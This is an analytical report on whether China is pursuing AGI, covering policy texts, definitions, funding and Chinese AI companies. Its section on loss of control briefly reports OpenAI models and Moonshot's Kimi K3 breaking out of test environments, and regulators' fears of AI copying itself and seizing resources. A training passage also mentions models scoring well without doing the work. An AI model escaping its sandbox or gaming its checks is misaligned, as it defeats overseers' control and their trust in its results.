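# Would China pursue and achieve AGI? What the geography of frontier AI research shows about who leads

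## What the question asks and who the actors are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. People disagree about the exact threshold, but the largest American technology companies are spending heavily in the hope of reaching it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, calls China America's only real competitor and says its best models are about six months behind America's, with a fraction of the investment.

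Analysts have argued for years about whether China is trying to build AGI too. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) called the story of a US-China race to AGI powerful but misleading. A month later, Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argued the opposite, that the Chinese state had already written AGI into its modernisation programme. In July 2026, Zhou's *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* reported an academic's warning that China faces a decline in power unless it overhauls how it innovates. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people answering different questions.

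### Wanting AGI, building it, and getting there first

Does China want AGI, could it build AGI, and would it try to be first? A yes to any one of these questions does little to answer the others.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic, quotes Yang Zhilin, chief executive of the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Moonshot plainly wants AGI, but it has struggled to find enough computing capacity even to serve its customers. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed that capacity. The shortage does not prove that Moonshot could never train an AGI, but it does show that a company's ambitions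 can far exceed its resources.

MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, is the reverse case. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that its Chinese peers widely regard it as a commercial firm with no AGI ambition. Yet in February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Many researchers at the leading American companies expect this kind of work to lead to AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. So a company can develop much of what AGI requires without naming AGI as its aim, and an analyst who only searches Chinese documents for the term will miss it.

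Being first is a separate question. A race here means a competition in which at least one side speeds up, and accepts greater sacrifices or risks, because it wants to reach AGI before a rival. The Chinese government's current five-year plan commits to "explore" paths to AGI, which shows some desire for it. But ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that the search company Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a licence. A government bent on winning would probably not have held back one of its own leading products. The sceptic also cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer dismisses this as diplomacy, which is hard to rule out. The licensing delay is better evidence because the government gave something up by waiting, though it dates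 from a time when Chinese chatbots were new and the stakes looked smaller.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin describes a story he often hears in Washington about why coming first matters, which he thinks is false. In that story, whoever reaches AGI first has it improve itself, soon has something far beyond human ability, and then rules the world. If the story is true, a six-month lead could be decisive and second place would be worth very little. If Graylin is right, a country that reaches AGI later can still get most of the benefits, and for less money.

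### Where the line for AGI falls

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026). (Legg is one of their co-authors at Google DeepMind.) The term has since become loose shorthand for several kinds of very capable AI. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposes a way to make it precise by dividing cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. Evaluators would test an AI system on unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and see where the system ranks among them.

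The difficulty of the test then depends on which people the system has to beat. A system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half the sample, while one at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in it. Other definitions use different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and expresses performance as a percentage. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old models, scored 27% and 57%, with long-term memory a major weakness. Expert surveys often ask about systems that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has described AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities.

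These choices change what one concludes about China. If AGI means AI that beats the median adult in every area, and the present lag holds, Chinese companies would reach it some months after American ones, and the delay would matter little. If AGI means AI good enough to take over AI research, the lag might grow, because the leader's systems would speed up the leader's own work.

There is also disagreement about whether AGI needs a body. Qian found that many prominent Chinese researchers expect human-level intelligence to require acting in the physical world, with robots feeding the results back into training. The leading American companies mostly picture software that writes better software. Funding for humanoid robots that looks like industrial policy under the American view would therefore count as AGI research under the Chinese one.

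The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or just "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's sceptic relies on the milder reading of official statements from 2023. Qian argues that this reading no longer works for the 2026 five-year plan, which lists the term separately from general-purpose large models.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also separates the two, and reserves "AGI" for human-level general capability. What China wants is much easier to answer for transformative AI, since VandeHei describes a government aim of integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. A country could conceivably transform itself that way with models that are merely good, if enough factories, hospitals and offices used them.

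Chinese companies may differ from American ones in how seriously they take artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they now take human-level AI seriously as a near prospect, but not superintelligence. He adds that opinion can shift quickly.

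On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition from existing law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. This definition includes spam filters. The White House also said that Xi Jinping had agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American announcements about "super intelligence" talks with China therefore refer to AI of every kind, and are not evidence of whether either side is pursuing superintelligence in the older sense.

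### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, so the models that qualify change over time. A frontier model usually becomes a cheap option within a year. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a US government plan for a firmer test, in which the National Security Agency would use a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify.

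A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Training happens in stages, and *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another recent model, gives the usual order as pretraining, then fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the training software nudges the parameters after each batch of errors. This takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. Engineers count it in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for every token:

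training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a realistic working speed, would take around five weeks. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models only that fraction counts toward the total. Developers also have to collect and clean trillions of tokens of text and code. They need people who can keep thousands of chips working in step for weeks, and those people are scarce.

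Developers next fine-tune the model on worked examples of good answers. After that, the model learns by trial and error. The developers of Motif 3 used a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and a checking program scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. The training data at this stage are tasks with checkable results, such as a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass. Skilled people have to build those tasks and notice when a model has found a way to score well without doing the work. This stage also needs compute, because every attempt requires running the model, and a hard task can take a long run.

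The last stage is running the finished model for users, which specialists call inference. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of K3's parameter files as 1.56 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about twenty of them just to hold one copy of K3. Serving many customers at once takes many copies, and Moonshot ran into this limit in July. Engineers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by getting more answers from each one. A company that serves many users also learns where its model fails, which helps it train the next one.

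K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. Lv (2026) notes in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that users may also modify it and train it further. Most of the top American models are closed, and customers can use them only through a paid service. Open weights spare others the cost of pretraining, but anyone running the model still needs the chips to do so.

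### The actors

"China" is shorthand for people who want different things. ChinaTalk came to see this shorthand as a flaw in its own question, because start-up founders dream of AGI while officials put practical results first.

On the government side, Xi Jinping and the Politburo, who lead the Communist Party, set national priorities. The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns them into plans and regulations.

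DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said outright that its goal is AGI. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, concentrates on AI agents that write software. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops Qwen, a family of open-weight models that developers around the world build on. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, trains its own models. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, China's main substitute for Nvidia's.

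Chinese developers are trying to catch up with three American ones: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

All of them depend on a short supply chain. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures those chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. None of the three is Chinese, which gives the United States and its allies leverage over Chinese AI that China cannot easily remove.

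The main events so far, in order:

- July 2017: the State Council issues the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the starting point of the history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2025).
- October 2022: the US government restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step, and convinces many foreign observers that Chinese companies are close behind.
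- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3, at that point the largest open-weight language model available, according to Fortune (2026).
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, and Trump says afterwards that they agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, while the disputes over AI chips and export controls stay open, as Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports.

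## What the Chinese government says and does about AGI

The effect of a Chinese policy text depends largely on its rank. Statements from the Politburo carry the most authority, though the official summaries of its meetings are short and often vague. The five-year plans rank next. The State Council drafts them along lines the Party leadership has already settled, and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approves them. The State Council also issues plans and "opinions" on single subjects to tell ministries and provinces what to work on. Ministries and regulators write the detailed rules, and provinces and cities add their own programmes, often with subsidies.

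A commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online forum discussion, says the Party usually ties the promotion of provincial leaders to the plan's priorities, which gives those officials a personal reason to take it seriously. But Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the current plan, that five-year plans long ago became high-level guidance. The annual government work report is closer to a task list for the year.

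After a big announcement, Party newspapers and journals publish articles that explain to officials how to interpret it. Some of these articles express the leadership's view and others only the view of the academic who signed them, and outsiders cannot always tell which is which.

### One term with two meanings

*Tongyong*, the first word of the Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能, *tongyong rengong zhineng*), means "for general use", so it can describe the range of jobs the AI is good for rather than the intelligence itself. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, reads it this way in DigiChina. A chatbot that translates, writes code and answers tax questions is *tongyong* in this modest sense, unlike a face-recognition program.

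Context sometimes makes the term's meaning clear. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has the same term in its Chinese name, and its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human being, which goes beyond a versatile chatbot. Official plans rarely define the term, so readers have to infer its meaning from the surrounding text and from what officials did next.

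### The texts, from 2017 to 2026

In its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, the State Council set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan's research topics include "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". In the Jamestown Foundation article, Matthew Johnson treats this as the start of a state AGI programme, but a line about mathematical theory commits the state to very little. His account is also not quite consistent, because he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence), although the phrase he quotes contains it.

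Xi Jinping told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI was a key lever for seizing the initiative in global technological competition. He urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field but did not use the term AGI.

China's top leadership first used the term in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Politburo stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" and an innovation ecosystem around it. According to the sceptic in ChinaTalk's dialogue, the People's Daily explained the term a couple of months later by contrasting specialised AI with AI that can do many tasks, and said the second kind was still in its "early stages". The believer replies that everyone was talking about human-level AI that spring, and that the Politburo must have discussed it. The newspaper's explanation is the only official one either of them cites, and it favours the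 sceptic, though the believer may be right about what the Politburo discussed.

In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. He asked for advances in basic theory and for chips and software that China controls. Johnson reads this as a tacit endorsement of AGI. But Xi could have said nearly all of it if he only wanted AI in factories and hospitals, because China couldn't count on AI there either if it depended on foreign chips.

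The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It aims for 70% use of new AI devices and agents in key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030, followed by an economy and society built around AI by 2035. These targets measure how widely people use AI, and a plan written mainly to reach AGI would probably also include at least one target for capability or computing power. Johnson points out that the plan also calls for scientific foundation models and new AI-driven ways of doing research, which suggests the State Council cares about more than adoption. However, such models would be worth building even if AGI never arrived.

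The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026 and runs to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The document is about 140 pages long and devotes half a sentence to AGI. After encouraging work on multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, the plan adds that China should "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

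Chorzempa notes that the drafters want to "accelerate" one AI initiative after another but only to "explore" AGI. They also set no date or budget for AGI and assigned no ministry to lead the work. The government work report of the same month does not mention AGI. Costigan concludes from this that Beijing regards AGI as a longer-term goal, worth including in a five-year plan but not in a one-year plan.

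She also takes the half-sentence to mean "general-purpose" AI, but the evidence is against this reading. China already had plenty of general-purpose chatbots by March 2026, so nobody needed to explore a path to them. The city of Beijing had also used almost the same words in May 2023, in measures on "exploring new paths toward AGI" through embodied and brain-inspired systems. And in January 2026 the People's Daily printed a stronger definition of AGI than the one it had offered in 2023. Its interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"), discusses both AGI and superintelligence. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), defines AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence. Zeng is a researcher and did not write the plan, but officials who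 read the Party's main newspaper had seen the term used in its human-level sense two months before the plan came out.

So the plan probably refers to AGI and gives it a low priority. Its drafters would have left AGI out, as the work report does, if they had thought it was fantasy, and would have given it more than half a sentence if they had thought it was close and decisive.

### The case that AGI is a state priority

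Johnson, whose argument does not rest on any single text, sees a Chinese state that pursues frontier research and broad adoption together and expects each to help the other. In his view, adoption brings in revenue and public support, and research gives China general AI that no foreign government can cut off. Officials' attention to factories is therefore not evidence against China pursuing AGI, because the factories are part of how it gets there.

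A weakness of the argument is that it is hard to refute. If spending on applications counts as AGI policy, almost any Chinese AI policy would confirm the argument. More useful evidence would be an action that a government interested only in applications would not take.

BIGAI is the best candidate. Beijing's city government founded it in 2020 with Peking and Tsinghua Universities, backed by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Education. Its director is Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision researcher who had spent years at the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu thinks that training on ever more text is the wrong route. His slogan is "small data, big tasks", meaning that an agent should learn from relatively little data by acting in an environment and pursuing goals, much as a child does. Officials began funding this work two years before ChatGPT, when it had no obvious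 commercial use, which suggests that the government had some interest in human-level AI. But large states fund many speculative research institutes. BIGAI would show that AGI is a top priority only if it had resources on the scale of a leading AI company, and Johnson reports no such sums.

Johnson also lists local programmes. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" contest with more than 120 companies. Anhui province ran another as part of a three-year plan for general AI, with more than 300 teams and subsidies worth millions of dollars for some winners who moved to the province. In April 2025 Shanghai announced AGI research covering embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Shanghai's list looks like a research agenda. The contests, which both had the word "application" in their names, seem to fit the sceptics' view better, that local officials have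 put a fashionable label on ordinary business projects.

The most detailed case comes from *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes the inland city of Wuhan as a test bed for a Chinese route to AGI that few people abroad have noticed. Two groups work in the same development zone there. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei have been building a "general AI platform" since 2021, based on a large model called Zidong Taichu, and they supply the platform to local industry. Researchers from Peking University, with Zhu as their chief scientist, are building a "large-scale social simulator".

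The simulator is a virtual society in which millions of simulated people, each with values and needs, interact in a three-dimensional environment. Its developers feed in data about individuals, groups and public services from the real city, then try a policy and observe how the simulated population responds. Zhu says the system can give early warning of social problems and monitor how people move around a megacity. Hannas and colleagues think it has a second purpose. An AI that manages a society also learns from it, and the developers hope this contact with real life will turn the system into AGI in a way that training on internet data cannot. China's main science-funding agency lists related work, including a "humanlike cognitive learning framework", in its 2025 guide for AGI research.

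A national science agency has a guide for AGI research, which is good evidence for Johnson's side. The Wuhan project is weaker evidence. Most of what is known about the simulator comes from its developers, who have an interest in making it sound grand. The uses they name, such as tracking crowds and modelling how opinions spread, would appeal to Chinese officials even if the software never became any smarter. If the project were mainly about social control, it would look much the same from outside.

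The hardware is also modest. The Wuhan AI Computing Center had grown to 400 petaflops by September 2024. If that figure counts 16-bit arithmetic, as such figures usually do, it equals roughly 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed. Training the previous section's example model, with 100 billion parameters, would take that many chips more than two years, and the centre also serves some 300 companies. Zhu's supporters would answer that his approach needs less computing power. They could settle this by showing that agents raised in the simulator can do things that text-trained models cannot, but Hannas and colleagues cite no such result.

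The Wuhan project is still worth watching because Chinese governments usually try a new technology in one city before taking it nationwide, and Wuhan has been a test city before. If Beijing copied the project in other cities and gave it far more computing power, the case that China has an unnoticed AGI programme would be much stronger.

### The case that it is not

ChinaTalk's sceptic looks at what the bureaucracy did after the Politburo spoke in 2023. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made AGI a focus of a new funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects it described would set up data centres with just 1,024 AI chips each by 2025, when American companies were already building clusters of around 100,000. If the ministry had thought the Politburo was ordering a push for human-level AI, it would hardly have settled for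 one per cent of that number. This is probably the best evidence of how officials understood the term at the time, but it is old. The 2026 plan went further, calling for national computing hubs and for exploring "ultra-large" clusters.

The sceptic also discusses DeepSeek's sudden fame in early 2025. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang to discuss that year's work report, and later met Xi. If Liang had won them over to his goal of AGI, the report would have been the natural place to mention it. The report instead promised "extensive application of large AI models" and support for AI phones and computers. At the meeting with Xi, the most prestigious seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD.

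The Wire China contrasts Chinese policy, which puts long-term development first, with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has argued that there is little evidence of a Chinese sprint to AGI and that Americans talk about the race far more than Chinese officials do. According to Brookings, Chinese developers are competing instead to get more out of each chip, win users worldwide with free models, and put AI into cars, phones and robots.

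Brookings describes Chinese behaviour well, but that behaviour is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. A country that wanted AGI badly and could not get enough chips would also work on efficiency and turn to robots, where its factories give it an advantage. Brookings says that necessity explains part of the pattern. Beijing's response when it can buy more chips is a better test. After Washington eased its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have bought as many as it could, though the limits may well be consistent with wanting AGI eventually, on hardware that nobody could cut off.

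Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says that Americans in the field have expected AGI for years and fit each new mathematical result or safety incident into that story. China's leaders, he says, look at the same events without that expectation. He says Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, though it is now by far the technology the leadership cares about most. Thompson reports that experts are less certain than they used to be that China has no interest in AGI, but his examples are mostly companies and researchers, not officials.

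Party theorists give another reason for the lack of talk about AGI. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), a feature in the Party theory magazine *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei writes that people do not really want AI to be another "mind" independent of humans, but a technical system that extends human abilities. For a Marxist, AI is a new tool of production, and a machine that replaces human judgement does not fit that view well. Yet Yang also complains that China has grown used to "follower-style innovation" and calls the move from following to leading the key problem to solve.

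Beijing has high hopes for AI in general. The editor's introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese scholar Di, calls Xi's belief that AI can fix all the country's problems "no less messianic" than the American faith in superintelligence. The two sides may differ more in what they hope AI will do than in how strongly they hope for it.

### Money and organisation

Under Mao, China developed nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite by central command, bringing scientists and scarce materials together in the "two bombs, one satellite" programme. Xi praises this kind of mobilisation in general terms, and Johnson believes that a similar "new national system" already directs AI. But ChinaTalk found no sign in early 2025 that Xi had applied this approach to AGI, and the 2026 plan did not announce such a project. The plan calls for giving leading companies more freedom to choose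 their technical routes, even on state-funded projects, and Charles Sun of Yale observes in DigiChina that the state is not telling companies which models to build.

There is a lot of state money, but nobody has published an AGI budget:

- After the 2017 plan, an AI "megaproject" received about $300 million, which officials divided among dozens of small research projects.
- In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, through loans, bonds, equity, insurance and leasing. The money covers AI of every kind, including robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials.
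- The third round of the national chip fund, known as the "Big Fund", holds $47 billion for semiconductors.
- Loans to small and medium technology companies reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and some large banks were aiming in March 2026 for about 30% growth in lending to innovative firms.

The Bank of China's promise averages $28 billion a year. The sceptic compares this with the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and its partners intended to spend on Stargate, a single American data-centre programme. Banks also want their loans back, which makes them poor backers of research that may take a decade to pay off. But some state money reaches companies that want AGI. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, and its founder says it aims to lead the world.

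Subsidies mostly steer companies towards Chinese hardware. The Ministry of Finance has proposed that public buyers treat domestic products as 20% cheaper when they compare bids. Some data centres that run on Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for electricity. Companies that want government contracts therefore adapt their models to Huawei's chips before anyone orders them to. These measures would make as much sense for a government that wants to protect its banks and hospitals from sanctions as for one preparing to build AGI without American chips.

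Pooling chips would be stronger evidence that China is racing to build AGI. Frontier training needs thousands of chips working in step, so a state in that race would take chips from many owners and put them in a few enormous sites. Beijing's main project, the National Unified Computing Power Network, instead sends computing jobs to data centres with spare capacity, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina. This gets more work out of existing chips, but scattered sites with ordinary links between them do not form one big training cluster. She reads the plan as an attempt to reduce waste after local governments built data centres without checking whether anyone needed them. Only the clause about "ultra-large" clusters points towards frontier training, and it again uses the verb "explore".

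A secret project could exist, but it seems unlikely at present because it would require hiding tens of thousands of advanced chips in a country where the leading developers complain of having too few.

AGI could still come from China. Washington has no state AGI project either, and American companies are pursuing AGI with their own money. China's lack of a central project shows that Beijing has not made AGI a national emergency, and that the most serious Chinese attempts are likely to come from companies.

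### Loss of control and the *Qiushi* article

Chinese regulators have been writing about AI escaping human control since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw a safety framework that September. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), its drafters could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. A second version, a year later, added that a sudden leap in intelligence could come first. In May 2026 regulators turned to AI agents and named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. In July, Xi said at a conference in Shanghai that AI should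 "always remain under human control".

A few days later, during a security test, two OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan (2026) calls loss of control a real risk and cites Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance. Zhong's answer is to govern AI faster while developing it, and "by no means" to refuse to develop it. He blames the incident on American laxity. Weeks later, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got past the limits of a test environment, this one at Britain's AI Security Institute.

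In September, the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development. Beijing dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Thorbecke thinks Chinese leaders worry more about people using AI to tear society apart. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that week about the danger that advanced American models pose to China's critical infrastructure.

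The strongest warning so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. The article adds that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi* republished the passage on its website eleven days later, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests that its editors still stood by it.

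According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, not as AI improving itself in a runaway loop. The rest of the sentence makes this reading difficult, because a burst of new products would not give AI goals of its own.

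The warning is one sentence in a long article, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. It would presumably come earlier if Qing Yuan expected an intelligence explosion soon. Qing Yuan complains that governance keeps falling behind technology, and proposes to speed it up with better tools for detecting risks and systems for emergency response. The article says industry should keep "reasonable" room to experiment within red lines. It recommends that international cooperation start with easy subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

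In a People's Daily article of 1 December, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system for AI development"), Zhang Hongshi (2026) calls for regulators to test and monitor high-risk AI throughout its life and to control which of these systems may enter use. Zhang heads a provincial academy of social sciences, so these are proposals and not rules. If adopted, they could delay a risky product by months, as licensing once delayed Baidu's chatbot. Like the existing frameworks, they cover how companies test, release and monitor their systems, but don't limit how large a model anyone may train.

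Zeng Yi comes closest to asking for a slowdown. China Daily ran his interview under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. He worries about superintelligence, which he expects to be harder to understand and control, but he foresees "broad application prospects" for AGI. An official who agreed with him could support caution about superintelligence and still want China to build AGI as soon as it can.

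The warnings weaken one part of the sceptical case. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's sceptic said that nobody in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, was "feeling the AGI". The believer answered that people only fear for human survival if they think AI could become powerful enough to threaten it. Now that *Qiushi* has printed such a warning, it is harder to argue that the idea has not reached the Party's upper levels, although the leadership has not changed its spending in response.

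## What Chinese AI companies are aiming for

Chinese founders talk about AGI far more openly than Chinese officials do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI", using the English letters, which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese term. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) collects this and several similar statements. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Z.ai, says he and his colleagues did not found the company simply to make money: "Our original goal is to explore what AGI ultimately is." Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot after a "moonshot" mission to reach AGI.

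In a speech in autumn 2025, Eddie Wu of Alibaba went further, treating human-level AI as a certainty and saying that "AI will certainly not stop at AGI" but would move on to a superintelligence that improves itself. He is an exception to jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies do not take superintelligence seriously. But Alibaba rents out the computing power that such a future would need, so Wu had a commercial reason to describe it.

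Tencent's and ByteDance's aims are less clear. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist. At a conference on AGI in Beijing in early 2026, he argued that "once a technical path is validated, Chinese teams can rapidly replicate" it and sometimes do better. He was describing a fast follower, which copies a leader's advances soon after they appear rather than trying to be first. ByteDance's leaders have been less explicit in public, but some of its researchers helped write a roadmap for self-improving AI in September 2026.

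Talk of AGI helps founders recruit researchers and attract investors, so their statements about it are weak evidence on their own. Outsiders can tell little from them about a company's aims. MiniMax's competitors, for example, think it has no AGI ambition, yet its founder, Yan Junjie, has explained on a podcast how he means to reach AGI with models that handle several kinds of media. Where the companies get their money and how they spend it are more useful evidence.

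### Who pays for them

| Company | Who pays | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Tencent, the battery maker CATL, a national AI fund and others | Access to its models for software developers |
| Moonshot | Private investors, including Alibaba and Tencent | Subscriptions to Kimi and access for developers |
| Z.ai | Shareholders and bondholders, through the Hong Kong stock exchange | Access to its models, and systems it installs for Chinese organisations |
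| Alibaba | Its own e-commerce and cloud businesses | Online retail services and cloud computing |
| ByteDance | Its own advertising business | Advertising on its video apps, and cloud and AI services |
| Tencent | Its own games, advertising and payments businesses | Games, advertising, payments and cloud computing |

The three large groups can pay for AI research out of profits from other products. The start-ups depend on investors, and in 2026 they raised far more than ever before.

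DeepSeek changed the most. The hedge fund High-Flyer had paid for its research, and Liang used to say that money was never the problem. But in April 2026 he began to raise outside money for the first time, and by the end of June he had about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), including some 20 billion of his own, according to *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* ("150 billion yuan in half a year: capital chases the 'technological idealist' Liang Wenfeng"; Kong, 2026). A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that powerful state-backed institutions took part.

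Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he was still pursuing AGI, and DeepSeek's first funding round left him firmly in control, as Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The new shareholders include companies in chips and power, and Kong thinks Liang cares more about having such partners than about getting the highest price. But DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027, and public shareholders may be less patient with research that earns nothing.

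Z.ai's share price shows how quickly investors' mood can change. Its shares started trading in January 2026 at HK$116, peaked at HK$2,980 in June and stood at HK$740 in mid-September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). The company still raised about $4 billion in July and another $5 billion in September. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, at a valuation of around $50 billion.

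### The turn to self-improvement

In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told an audience of officials and investors in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She said her team could already see a practical way to do it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*). By the autumn Z.ai had a result and planned to go well beyond it.

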